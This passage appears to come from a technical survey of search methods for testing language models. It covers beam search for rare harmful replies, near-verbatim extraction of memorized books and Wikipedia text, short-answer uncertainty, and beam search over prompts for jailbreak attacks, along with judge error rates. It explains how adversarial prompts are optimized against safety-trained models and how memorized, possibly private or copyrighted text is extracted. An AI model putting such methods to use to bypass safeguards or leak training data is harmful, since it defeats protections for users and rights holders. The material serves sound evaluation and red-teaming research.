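*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged reply independently has a 22% chance of being harmful, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 12 is. But replies from a beam often share most of their text, so a judge that is wrong about one will probably be wrong about others too. Having a person read the flagged replies is a better check, and it would take little work here because the guided search succeeded on only 281 of the 1,024 combinations of model and request.

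### Testing closed models

Beam search and the guided search both need the model's next-token probabilities and a way to make the model continue from partial replies that the program chooses. Anyone can run them on an open model. A tester who receives only finished text from a closed model can't run either search or calculate how probable a harmful reply is, and so can't check whether a rare one is above the threshold.

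The importance sampling method from Angell and colleagues needs even more access, because it requires the model's weights. They suggest that future versions might need only next-token probabilities and the ability to write the start of a reply.

An interface that lists only the most probable tokens can be enough for some searches. If it lists the top 20 at each step and lets the tester continue from any partial reply, the tester can run a beam search of width 20 as usual. But the lists aren't enough to rule out a harmful reply that uses an unlisted token, unless the decoding scheme removes those tokens anyway.

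Outside testers can still draw random samples and calculate an upper limit on the total probability of harmful replies, but doing this on a large scale has practical problems. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded closed models partly because sending harmful requests often got accounts suspended. Companies also update or withdraw models without notice, so samples collected over several weeks may come from different versions.

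A full search of a closed model therefore requires the developer's cooperation. The result would also apply only to the model itself. If the deployed product checks replies with a separate filter, a harmful reply found by the search might never reach users.

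## Recovering memorized text and short answers with a narrow beam

When Lin and colleagues searched for harmful replies, beam search found about as many as random sampling did. Beam search does far better with text that a model has memorized from its training data. Cooper and colleagues designed their search to measure leaks of memorized text, which matter because the text may be private or under copyright. They usually take 100 tokens from a training document, prompt the model with the first 50, and estimate how likely it is to continue with the other 50.

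### What near-verbatim extraction measures

The probability of an exact continuation is easy to calculate. A program feeds all 100 tokens to the model in one pass and multiplies the probabilities of the last 50. But a model may reproduce a passage with one comma missing, and a test for exact matches would count that as a failure. Cooper and colleagues therefore define the near-verbatim extraction probability as the total probability of every continuation close to the original:

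p_near(x) = Σ P(y|x), summed over every y with distance(y, original) ≤ 5

The distance is usually the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. A passage counts as extractable if the total probability is at least 0.001. The probabilities are for top-k sampling with k = 40, so any token outside the model's top 40 has probability zero.

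Like the total harmful probability, this is a sum over a huge number of replies. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a 50-token passage has about 1.6 million versions with at most one replaced token, and 1.25 trillion with at most two. Nearly all of them are nonsense with negligible probability, but scoring them all would be infeasible.

Sampling avoids the list but needs many draws. A tester draws M samples and estimates p, the probability of a close match, as the share that are close to the original. When p is small, the relative standard error of this estimate is about 1/√(pM). For a 10% error when p is 0.001, the tester needs 1/(0.1² × 0.001), or 100,000 samples, for a single passage. About 3,000 samples give a 95% chance of at least one match, but one match is too few to estimate p well.

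### A lower bound from the beam's outputs

Cooper and colleagues instead run a beam search of width 20 and add up the probabilities of the continuations that match. They call the method decoding-constrained beam search because it ranks partial continuations by their probabilities under the decoding scheme, here top-k sampling. Each of the 20 partial continuations has 40 possible last tokens, and the search skips pruning at the last step, so it returns up to 800 complete continuations without further calls to the model.

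The 800 outputs are all different, and the program computes the exact probability of each. Adding up the probabilities of the matching outputs gives a lower bound on the true total, because the terms left out can't be negative. Unlike a sampled estimate, this bound has no random error.

One example uses Llama 1 13B and a famous sentence about Tom and Daisy from *The Great Gatsby*, with a 32-token continuation. The most probable output has probability 0.148 and differs from the book by one token. The exact text comes second with 0.143, so a test that compared only the greedy reply with the book would miss it. The probabilities of the near matches among the 800 outputs add up to 0.716, so the model reproduces the sentence almost word for word in at least 71% of samples.

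The beam processes 1,030 tokens, about as many as 20 samples do, while 100,000 samples require about 4.9 million. This comparison somewhat overstates the beam's advantage, because the samples give an estimate with a known margin of error, while the beam gives a lower bound that could be far below the true value. Detecting a match requires 3,000 samples, or about 140 times as many tokens as the beam processes.

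Cooper and colleagues checked the bound against sampling for one *Gatsby* passage with Llama 2 7B. The bound was about 0.01, or 89.4% of the average estimate from three runs of 10,000 samples. We calculate that the sampled estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 11%, so the bound could be anywhere from 81% of the true total to nearly all of it. At this probability, twenty samples would include no match about 80% of the time.

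### Why memorized text stays in the beam

As an earlier section explained, a 50-token continuation with probability 0.001 averages about 0.87 per token, and at least 41 of its tokens must be the model's first choice. Few of the others can rank low, because the token ranked Rth has a probability of at most 1/R. At most two of the 50 can fall outside the model's top ten, and at most one can rank 40th or lower.

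Such a continuation therefore usually stays in the beam. The 1/p guarantee would require a width of 1,000 here, so a width of 20 works only if real text is easier to recover than the worst case.

This argument applies to a single continuation, but the extraction probability is a total across different versions of the text. If 1,000 versions share a total of 0.001 equally, each has a probability of one in a million, an average of 0.76 per token. The beam is then more likely to drop them, and it may not have room for them all.

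For example, suppose that at each of 50 steps the original token has probability 0.9 and one acceptable variant has probability 0.1. The model then makes at most five replacements 62% of the time. By our calculation, a beam of width 20 captures only about 0.018 of probability out of that 62%. This is well above 0.001, so the passage would correctly be classified as extractable, but the total would be underestimated by a factor of about 35.

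The search also gives an upper bound, which, like the earlier one for harmful replies, counts everything the search didn't return as a near match. If the returned outputs have a total probability of 0.05 and the near matches among them have 0.01, the true probability of a near match is between 0.01 and 0.96. Cooper and colleagues describe the upper bound as very loose and use only the lower one.

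### What the search found

The table shows how many of 10,000 Wikipedia passages counted as extractable from OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data.

| Allowed difference | Greedy reply matches | Probability of at least 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61% | 1.42% by beam, 1.61% by direct scoring |
| Up to five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% by beam |

The beam's 2.57% is more than four times the 0.61% from exact greedy matching, but part of that gap comes from the beam test's looser matching rule, which allows five edits. Greedy decoding reaches 1.62% under the same rule, so the beam finds about 1.6 times as many passages.

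These matches don't seem to be coincidences. Cooper and colleagues ran the same tests on 5,000 Wikipedia articles created after the model's training data ended. Across three sizes of OLMo 2, only five counted as extractable, and the researchers traced all five to boilerplate or copied text that existed before the cutoff.

Near matches mattered even more for *The Great Gatsby*. With Llama 2 70B, 4,324 of 13,390 passages were extractable, and 1,606 of these qualified only because of near matches. For 1,289 of those, the exact text had probability zero because it included a token outside the model's top 40. Many of the differences were trivial. In one passage, a version that differed only in the spacing around a dash had a probability of 0.777.

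The passages begin every 20 characters and overlap heavily, so the 1,606 passages represent far fewer separate pieces of text.

#### How many passages the beam missed

Direct scoring gives the true probability of the exact text, so it can reveal passages the beam missed. For OLMo 2 32B, 161 passages had a probability of at least 0.001, and the beam missed 19 of them. Across three OLMo and four Pythia models, the beam found 80% to 94% as many such passages as direct scoring did. The passages it missed had relatively low probabilities, and rounding differences between the two calculations may explain a few of the misses.

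This is a good result for a beam with a fiftieth of the width that would guarantee success, but the beam can still miss text that 3,000 samples would very likely find.

### The effect of a wider beam and a known target

Doubling the beam width made little difference to the results. For Llama 2 70B on *Winnie-the-Pooh*, increasing the width from 20 to 40 raised the number of extractable passages from 962 to 988 and nearly doubled the running time. The average extraction probability changed by less than 5% for all three sizes of Llama 2. In our example with a variant at every step, doubling the width would raise the bound by about 70%, so real memorized passages seem to have much more concentrated probabilities than the example. These small changes don't rule out a long tail of very improbable versions, though.

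Those runs used a version of the search that drops a partial continuation as soon as it can no longer end within five edits of the original. Without this rule, a beam of width 20 found 895 passages instead of 962. Pruning against the known text therefore found more additional passages than doubling the beam width did, and it made the search about 10% faster.

A tester looking for harmful replies has no original text to compare them with. Using a judge, the tester can guess which partial replies are promising, but can't prove that a reply that begins harmlessly will stay harmless.

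The definition of a near match mattered even more. When Cooper and colleagues judged the unguided search's outputs by BLEU, requiring a score of at least 75 out of 100, the count rose from 895 to 1,012. Most of the extra passages differed from the book in formatting or punctuation, which can add up to more than five token edits without changing the words.

### Memorized text that the beam can't reach

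A high probability isn't always evidence of memorization, because a capable model can predict some text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg et al., 2026) therefore compares training text with similar text from after the training cutoff. Greedy decoding from OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next 10 tokens of 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data. The false-positive rate, measured on newer articles, was about a quarter as high, at 1.84%. For 50-token continuations, the match rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%, so a long match is much stronger evidence of memorization.

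Even a tiny probability can be evidence that a model memorized a passage from a book, because long passages of unseen prose are even less probable. For *The Da Vinci Code*, a comparison with a later novel by the same author set the probability threshold for Llama 3.1 70B at 10⁻²¹. The next table shows how much of the book each method covers.

| Method | Exact text | Near matches |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, most probable output only | 6.1% | 13.6% |
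| Beam, 20 most probable outputs | 10.1% | 16.9% |
| Beam, all 800 outputs | 10.4% | 17.1% |
| Within reach of 100,000 samples | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| Estimated probability above 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 51.5% |

Using about as much compute as 20 samples, the beam recovered most of what 100,000 samples would be expected to find. It also recovered near matches for 2.3% of the book that would probably not appear in 100,000 samples. Reading only the most probable output would have missed over 40% of the exact text that the beam found.

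In the last row, the true figure in the right-hand column must be at least 68.5%, because the exact text is itself one of the near matches. The reported figure is only 51.5% because it is a lower bound from beam search, which misses exact text at very low probabilities. A 50-token passage with probability 10⁻²¹ averages only 0.38 per token, so a narrow beam can easily drop it.

Users would see very little of this improbable text. In their follow-up, Cooper and colleagues calculate that producing the passage, which has a probability of 10⁻²¹, would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second. They therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for memorized text that can be obtained within a realistic number of queries.

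### Short answers

Narrow beams can also help to estimate how uncertain a model is about a short answer. Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, compare the model's answer, y*, with the other answers it might have given. If s(y, y*) is the similarity in meaning between two answers, from 0 to 1, the uncertainty is the average dissimilarity:

U = Σ P(y|x) × (1 − s(y, y*))

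The usual method estimates this average from M random samples, but when answers are short, many of the samples are duplicates. In a test with Gemma 3 4B and ten samples per trivia question, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one when the answer was two to four tokens long. A beam of width M gives M different answers. Each answer's weight is its probability divided by the total probability of the beam's answers.

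The beam's estimate is wrong to the extent that the answers it leaves out differ from the ones it includes. Let m be the total probability of the beam's answers, and D the difference between the average dissimilarity inside and outside the beam. The beam has the smaller expected squared error when

(1 − m) × |D| < σ/√M

where σ is the standard deviation of the dissimilarity across the model's answers. The left side is the beam's error and the right side is the typical error of M samples.

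Fadeeva and colleagues conclude that the beam is always better than sampling when m > 1 − 1/(2√M), which is 0.842 for ten answers. This doesn't follow, because they substitute the largest possible σ where the proof needs the smallest. Suppose the beam's ten answers all mean the same as y* and have a total probability of m = 0.87, while every other answer means something completely different. The true uncertainty is 0.13 and the beam's estimate is 0, an error of 0.13. Ten samples have a smaller typical error, √(0.87 × 0.13 / 10) or about 0.11, even though 0.87 is above the threshold.

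Substituting the lower bound σ² ≥ m(1 − m)D² into the condition corrects the threshold to m > M/(M + 1), or 0.909 for ten answers. The beam is therefore safe to prefer if it leaves out less than 1/(M + 1) of the probability. The beam passed the original threshold on 22.7% of 2,000 trivia questions, and on 30% to 40% of those with answers of up to three tokens. The share that passes the corrected threshold can't be higher and is probably lower.

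Experiments suggest that the beam is often more accurate even below the threshold. Fadeeva and colleagues tested five uncertainty measures on six models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, using six sets of questions. They scored each measure by how well it singled out the model's poor answers, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Averaged over the question sets, the beam version scored at least as high as the sampling version in all 30 combinations of measure and model.

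Most of the gains were small, and some were well within the margin of error. On the measure defined above, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.505 to 0.543. For Gemma 3 4B, the advantage was gone once answers reached about seven tokens. The study didn't test long replies.

### Why harmful replies are harder for a beam

In both tasks, a few outputs hold much of the probability the tester wants to measure. The versions of a memorized passage often differ only in punctuation, and a short answer can't vary much. A harmful reply in the model's own words can take far more forms. The earlier estimate for Llama 3.1 8B was about 730,000 typical replies of 50 tokens.

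If that many harmful replies shared a total probability of 0.001 equally, even 800 harmful outputs from a width-20 search would account for only about a thousandth of that probability. For a memorized passage with the same total probability, a dozen versions might account for most of it, and the search could return them all.

Harmful responses are also harder to find than memorized text because a harmful request makes a safety-trained model more likely to refuse, and refusals can then fill the beam. The opening of a memorized passage, by contrast, makes the rest of that passage more likely.

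Some harmful outputs resemble the cases where beams work well. A model might have memorized a private phone number or a page of dangerous instructions, or its harmful answer might be a single word. A narrow beam is a sensible first search for such outputs. If the tester already has the exact text, scoring it directly takes even less compute and gives its probability, however small.

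## Beam search over prompts

Some red-teaming tools run the beam over the prompt instead of the reply. The tester chooses a reply that would count as a failure, often just its opening words. The program then extends several candidate prompts at once and keeps the B candidates that make this reply most probable. If t is the chosen reply and x a candidate prompt, the score is

score(x) = log P(t|x)

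The score doesn't depend on how probable the prompt is, so a string of nonsense can score better than a sensible question. *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (Sadasivan, Saha and colleagues, 2024) showed that beam search over prompts was fast and effective on models of that time.

Of the four targets described earlier, this search comes closest to the most dangerous prompt. But it may not find the highest-scoring prompt, and that prompt may not be the one most likely to cause harm.

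### Why the guarantees fail

Both guarantees that hold for replies fail for prompts, because adding a token to a prompt can raise or lower the probability of the chosen reply, whereas adding a token to a reply can only lower that reply's probability.

Suppose prompts consist of two words from a vocabulary of 1,000. The chosen reply has probability 0.001 after the single word "k" and 0.01 after any other single word. Its probability is 0.9 after the pair "k m" and at most 0.02 after any other pair. A beam of width 999 drops "k" at the first step and returns a prompt that scores 0.02 or less. In a search over replies, even greedy decoding would always find a reply with probability 0.9.

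Exact search fails for the same reason, because its rule for discarding prefixes would remove k as well.

The 1/p guarantee relied on the candidates' probabilities adding up to at most 1, but the probabilities of one reply after different prompts can add up to far more. For example, a thousand prompts could each give the chosen reply a probability of 0.9.

The only general limit left on how well a prompt can do is that no probability exceeds 1. If a search finds a prompt that gives the chosen reply a probability of 0.9, no other prompt can make that reply more than about 1.11 times as likely. If the highest probability it finds is one in a million, the true maximum could be anywhere from there to nearly 1. Checking every ten-token prompt would mean scoring about 10⁴⁵ prompts.

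Beam search's miss rates in translation apply to prompt search only by analogy. In most of those misses, the beam dropped an empty output too early, and prompt search has no obvious counterpart.

### How far the prompt is from the best one

Researchers can still show that a search has missed the best prompt by finding a better one. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) did this in *ADAPT*, a paper on interpretability rather than attacks. They looked for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature, a direction in a model's internal activations that seems to represent one concept. They read the activation at the last token, so every token the beam appends moves the point of measurement. If a feature responds to a single word, they expect an append-only beam to end up repeating that word, even if putting different text before the word would activate the feature more strongly.

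For 84.0% of 486 features in Gemma 2 2B, plain beam search with a width of 128 found a text with a lower activation than a second method did. The second method starts from a beam and then also changes tokens inside the text. Plain beam search therefore missed the best text for at least 84.0% of the features. The rate may be different for jailbreaks, where the score is a different quantity, but the result shows that a fairly wide beam can miss better prompts most of the time.

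In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested prompt searches on cases with a known solution. They used brute force to find prompts that made GPT-2, a small early model, produce a particular rare but harmless output. Then they checked whether two automated methods could find any prompt that did the same. The better method succeeded in 11.1% of cases, and in 30.6% when it could use ten times as many tokens. Neither method was a beam search, and both are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current tools. The test is still useful because a working prompt is known to exist, so a failure shows that the search is weak, not that the model is robust.

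In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents devised search methods that reached a loss (the negative of the score) about ten times lower than the best of 25 earlier methods after tuning. The earlier methods had therefore not come close to finding the best prompts.

### Beams over whole conversations

A candidate that scores badly now may still lead to high scores later, so one remedy is to rank candidates by the scores they are likely to lead to. *Value Probes* (Jao and Lampinen, 2026) does this in an auditing tool that searches over turns of conversation instead of tokens. The tool keeps four conversations at a time, and another model proposes two next messages for each. The tool then uses the tested model's internal activations to predict the scores a judge will later give each of the eight resulting conversations, and ranks them by those predictions.

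The audits covered three sizes of Gemma 3 and 18 unwanted behaviors, such as flattering users' delusions. Each audit's result was the highest score, from 0 to 1, that a judge gave at any point. The baseline was Petri, a standard tool in which the auditing model itself decides when to go back and try something else. Both methods could use the same number of tokens.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
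|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over Petri from a beam that keeps four conversations at random | +0.24 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Further gain from ranking by predicted scores | +0.06 to +0.10 | +0.06 to +0.10 | +0.06 to +0.10 |

Most of the improvement came from keeping several conversations open, without ranking them. This is good evidence that the baseline had been missing failures. But a prediction, unlike a partial reply's probability, isn't an upper bound, so the new tool can't show how much it still misses.

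### From a high score to actual harm

Even the highest-scoring prompt may not be the most dangerous one, because the score usually covers only the opening of a reply, and the model can still disavow that opening later. In a few of the tests by Carlini and colleagues, the model produced the abusive phrase they wanted and then said that it was joking or that such language was inappropriate.

Conversely, the search could rank a prompt low even if it led to other harmful replies 20% of the time, because the score leaves those replies out, as do the forecasts based on one fixed sentence.

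Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, measured how well prompt search reduces this gap. They ran five published methods against four open models on 100 harmful requests, and sampled many replies to the prompts from each stage of the search. Only two of the methods consistently produced better prompts as they ran. The beam-based method did so on just one model, Llama 3.1 8B.

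Where searching helped, it mainly reduced refusals. Among the replies that weren't refusals, the share that was seriously harmful hardly changed on most models. A method that rewards harmfulness directly showed the same pattern, so it doesn't seem to be fully explained by the score, which rewards a compliant opening and ignores what follows. Beyer and colleagues leave the reason open. They also found that further searching sometimes makes a prompt less effective, which they had assumed couldn't happen. This resembles the beam search curse, where more search can give a worse result.

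*A Coin Flip for Safety* similarly reports that human ratings of harm stayed largely flat as attacks continued optimizing. But its labelers saw only replies that a judge had already flagged, so the flat ratings don't rule out that later prompts produced more flagged replies. Both results would fit a search that makes a model comply more often without making its compliant replies more harmful.

### Better prompts or more replies

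A tester can use a fixed amount of computation to improve the prompt or to sample more replies. Beyer and colleagues found that sampling more replies raised measured success by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation. Testers usually check only one greedy reply, which misses many harmful ones, as an earlier section showed. In prompt search, this also wastes most of the effort that went into the prompt.

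The table compares their beam-based method with no prompt search. It gives the percentage of requests for which a judge flagged at least one reply.

| Model | Searched prompt, 1 reply | Searched prompt, 50 replies | Plain request, 100 replies | Plain request, 1,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 9% | 27% | 32% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 52% | 44% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B with a defense called circuit breakers | 1% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
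| Llama 2 7B with extra refusal training | 0% | 4% | 4% | 9% |

One step of the beam-based search takes about as much computation as 50 replies, and a full run has up to 40 steps, so we calculate that a full run takes about as much as 2,000 replies. Sampling 1,000 replies to the plain request took half that computation and led to more flagged requests on all four models.

This lead may partly come from false alarms, since the judge checked 20 times as many replies. Two people checked 400 flagged replies. They agreed with the judge on 59% of the single greedy replies, and on 54% of the replies that were the only one flagged out of several. If every success in the last column depended on one flagged reply, the 61% for Llama 3.1 8B would fall to about 33%. The true figure is probably higher, because many requests will have had several flagged replies.

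Beyer and colleagues' corrected success rates don't resolve the question. For the beam-based method with one reply on Llama 3.1 8B, they lower the rate from 21% to 17%, but multiplying 21% by 59% gives about 12%.

The number of replies per request can also change which model looks safer. Under another of the five methods, Gemma 3 1B failed on 25% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B on 32% when each request got one reply. With 50 replies per request, Gemma failed on 73% and Llama on 65%.

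### What a failed prompt search says about robustness

When a prompt search finds nothing, it shows only that this program, with this width and budget, didn't find a prompt whose sampled replies the judge flagged. It doesn't put an upper limit on how likely an untried prompt is to produce a harmful reply. If a wider beam also fails, that adds some evidence that no such prompt exists, but it isn't proof unless the search has tried every prompt.

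A failed search is evidence that no working prompt exists, and its strength depends on how often the search succeeds when one does. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a working prompt exists. If the search would find it 11% of the time, as in the test on GPT-2, a failure lowers that chance only to 47%. If the search would find it 90% of the time, a failure lowers the chance to 9%. Few testers know this rate for their own tool, but they could estimate it on models with planted weaknesses. The estimate would apply to real weaknesses only if they were about as hard to find as the planted ones.

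A report of a failed search should therefore include:

- The beam width, the number of candidates per step, the longest prompt allowed and the number of separate runs. Without these, nobody can repeat the search or tell how much of the space it covered.
- The total computation, including any other models the search used. Nguyen and colleagues point out that two methods can produce the same number of replies at very different cost.
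- The number of replies sampled from each prompt and the decoding settings. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, criticize a published comparison of two attacks with success rates of 89% and 31%. The first rate allowed 392 replies per request and the second only one.
- The result of spending the same computation on the plain request, as a baseline.
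- The judge, its definition of harm and its error rates on replies from this model and this kind of search.

The choice of judge can matter more than everything else on the list. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, one type of attack succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time under a stricter judge. Many of the replies only rephrased the request.

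A single accuracy figure for the judge isn't enough either. If a share α of replies is truly harmful, the judge will on average report

measured rate = (share of harmful replies caught) × α + (share of harmless replies flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful replies half the time. The judge labels about 80% of each model's replies correctly, yet its labels give harmful-reply rates of 60% for the first model and 46% for the second. This happens if the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 30% of harmless ones from the first model, but 76% and 16% from the second.

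Error rates from another study are a poor substitute for rates measured on the search's own replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* used the same judge as Beyer and colleagues to select its replies, but its labelers considered only 22% of them harmful, compared with 54% to 59% in Beyer and colleagues' study. The studies differed in their models, attacks and labeling rules. Adding more judges may not help, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found kinds of request on which several judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. To measure the error rate, a tester has to have people label a sample of the search's replies. The sample has to include some replies that the judge passed as harmless, because a search that appears to have failed may have found a harmful reply that the judge missed.
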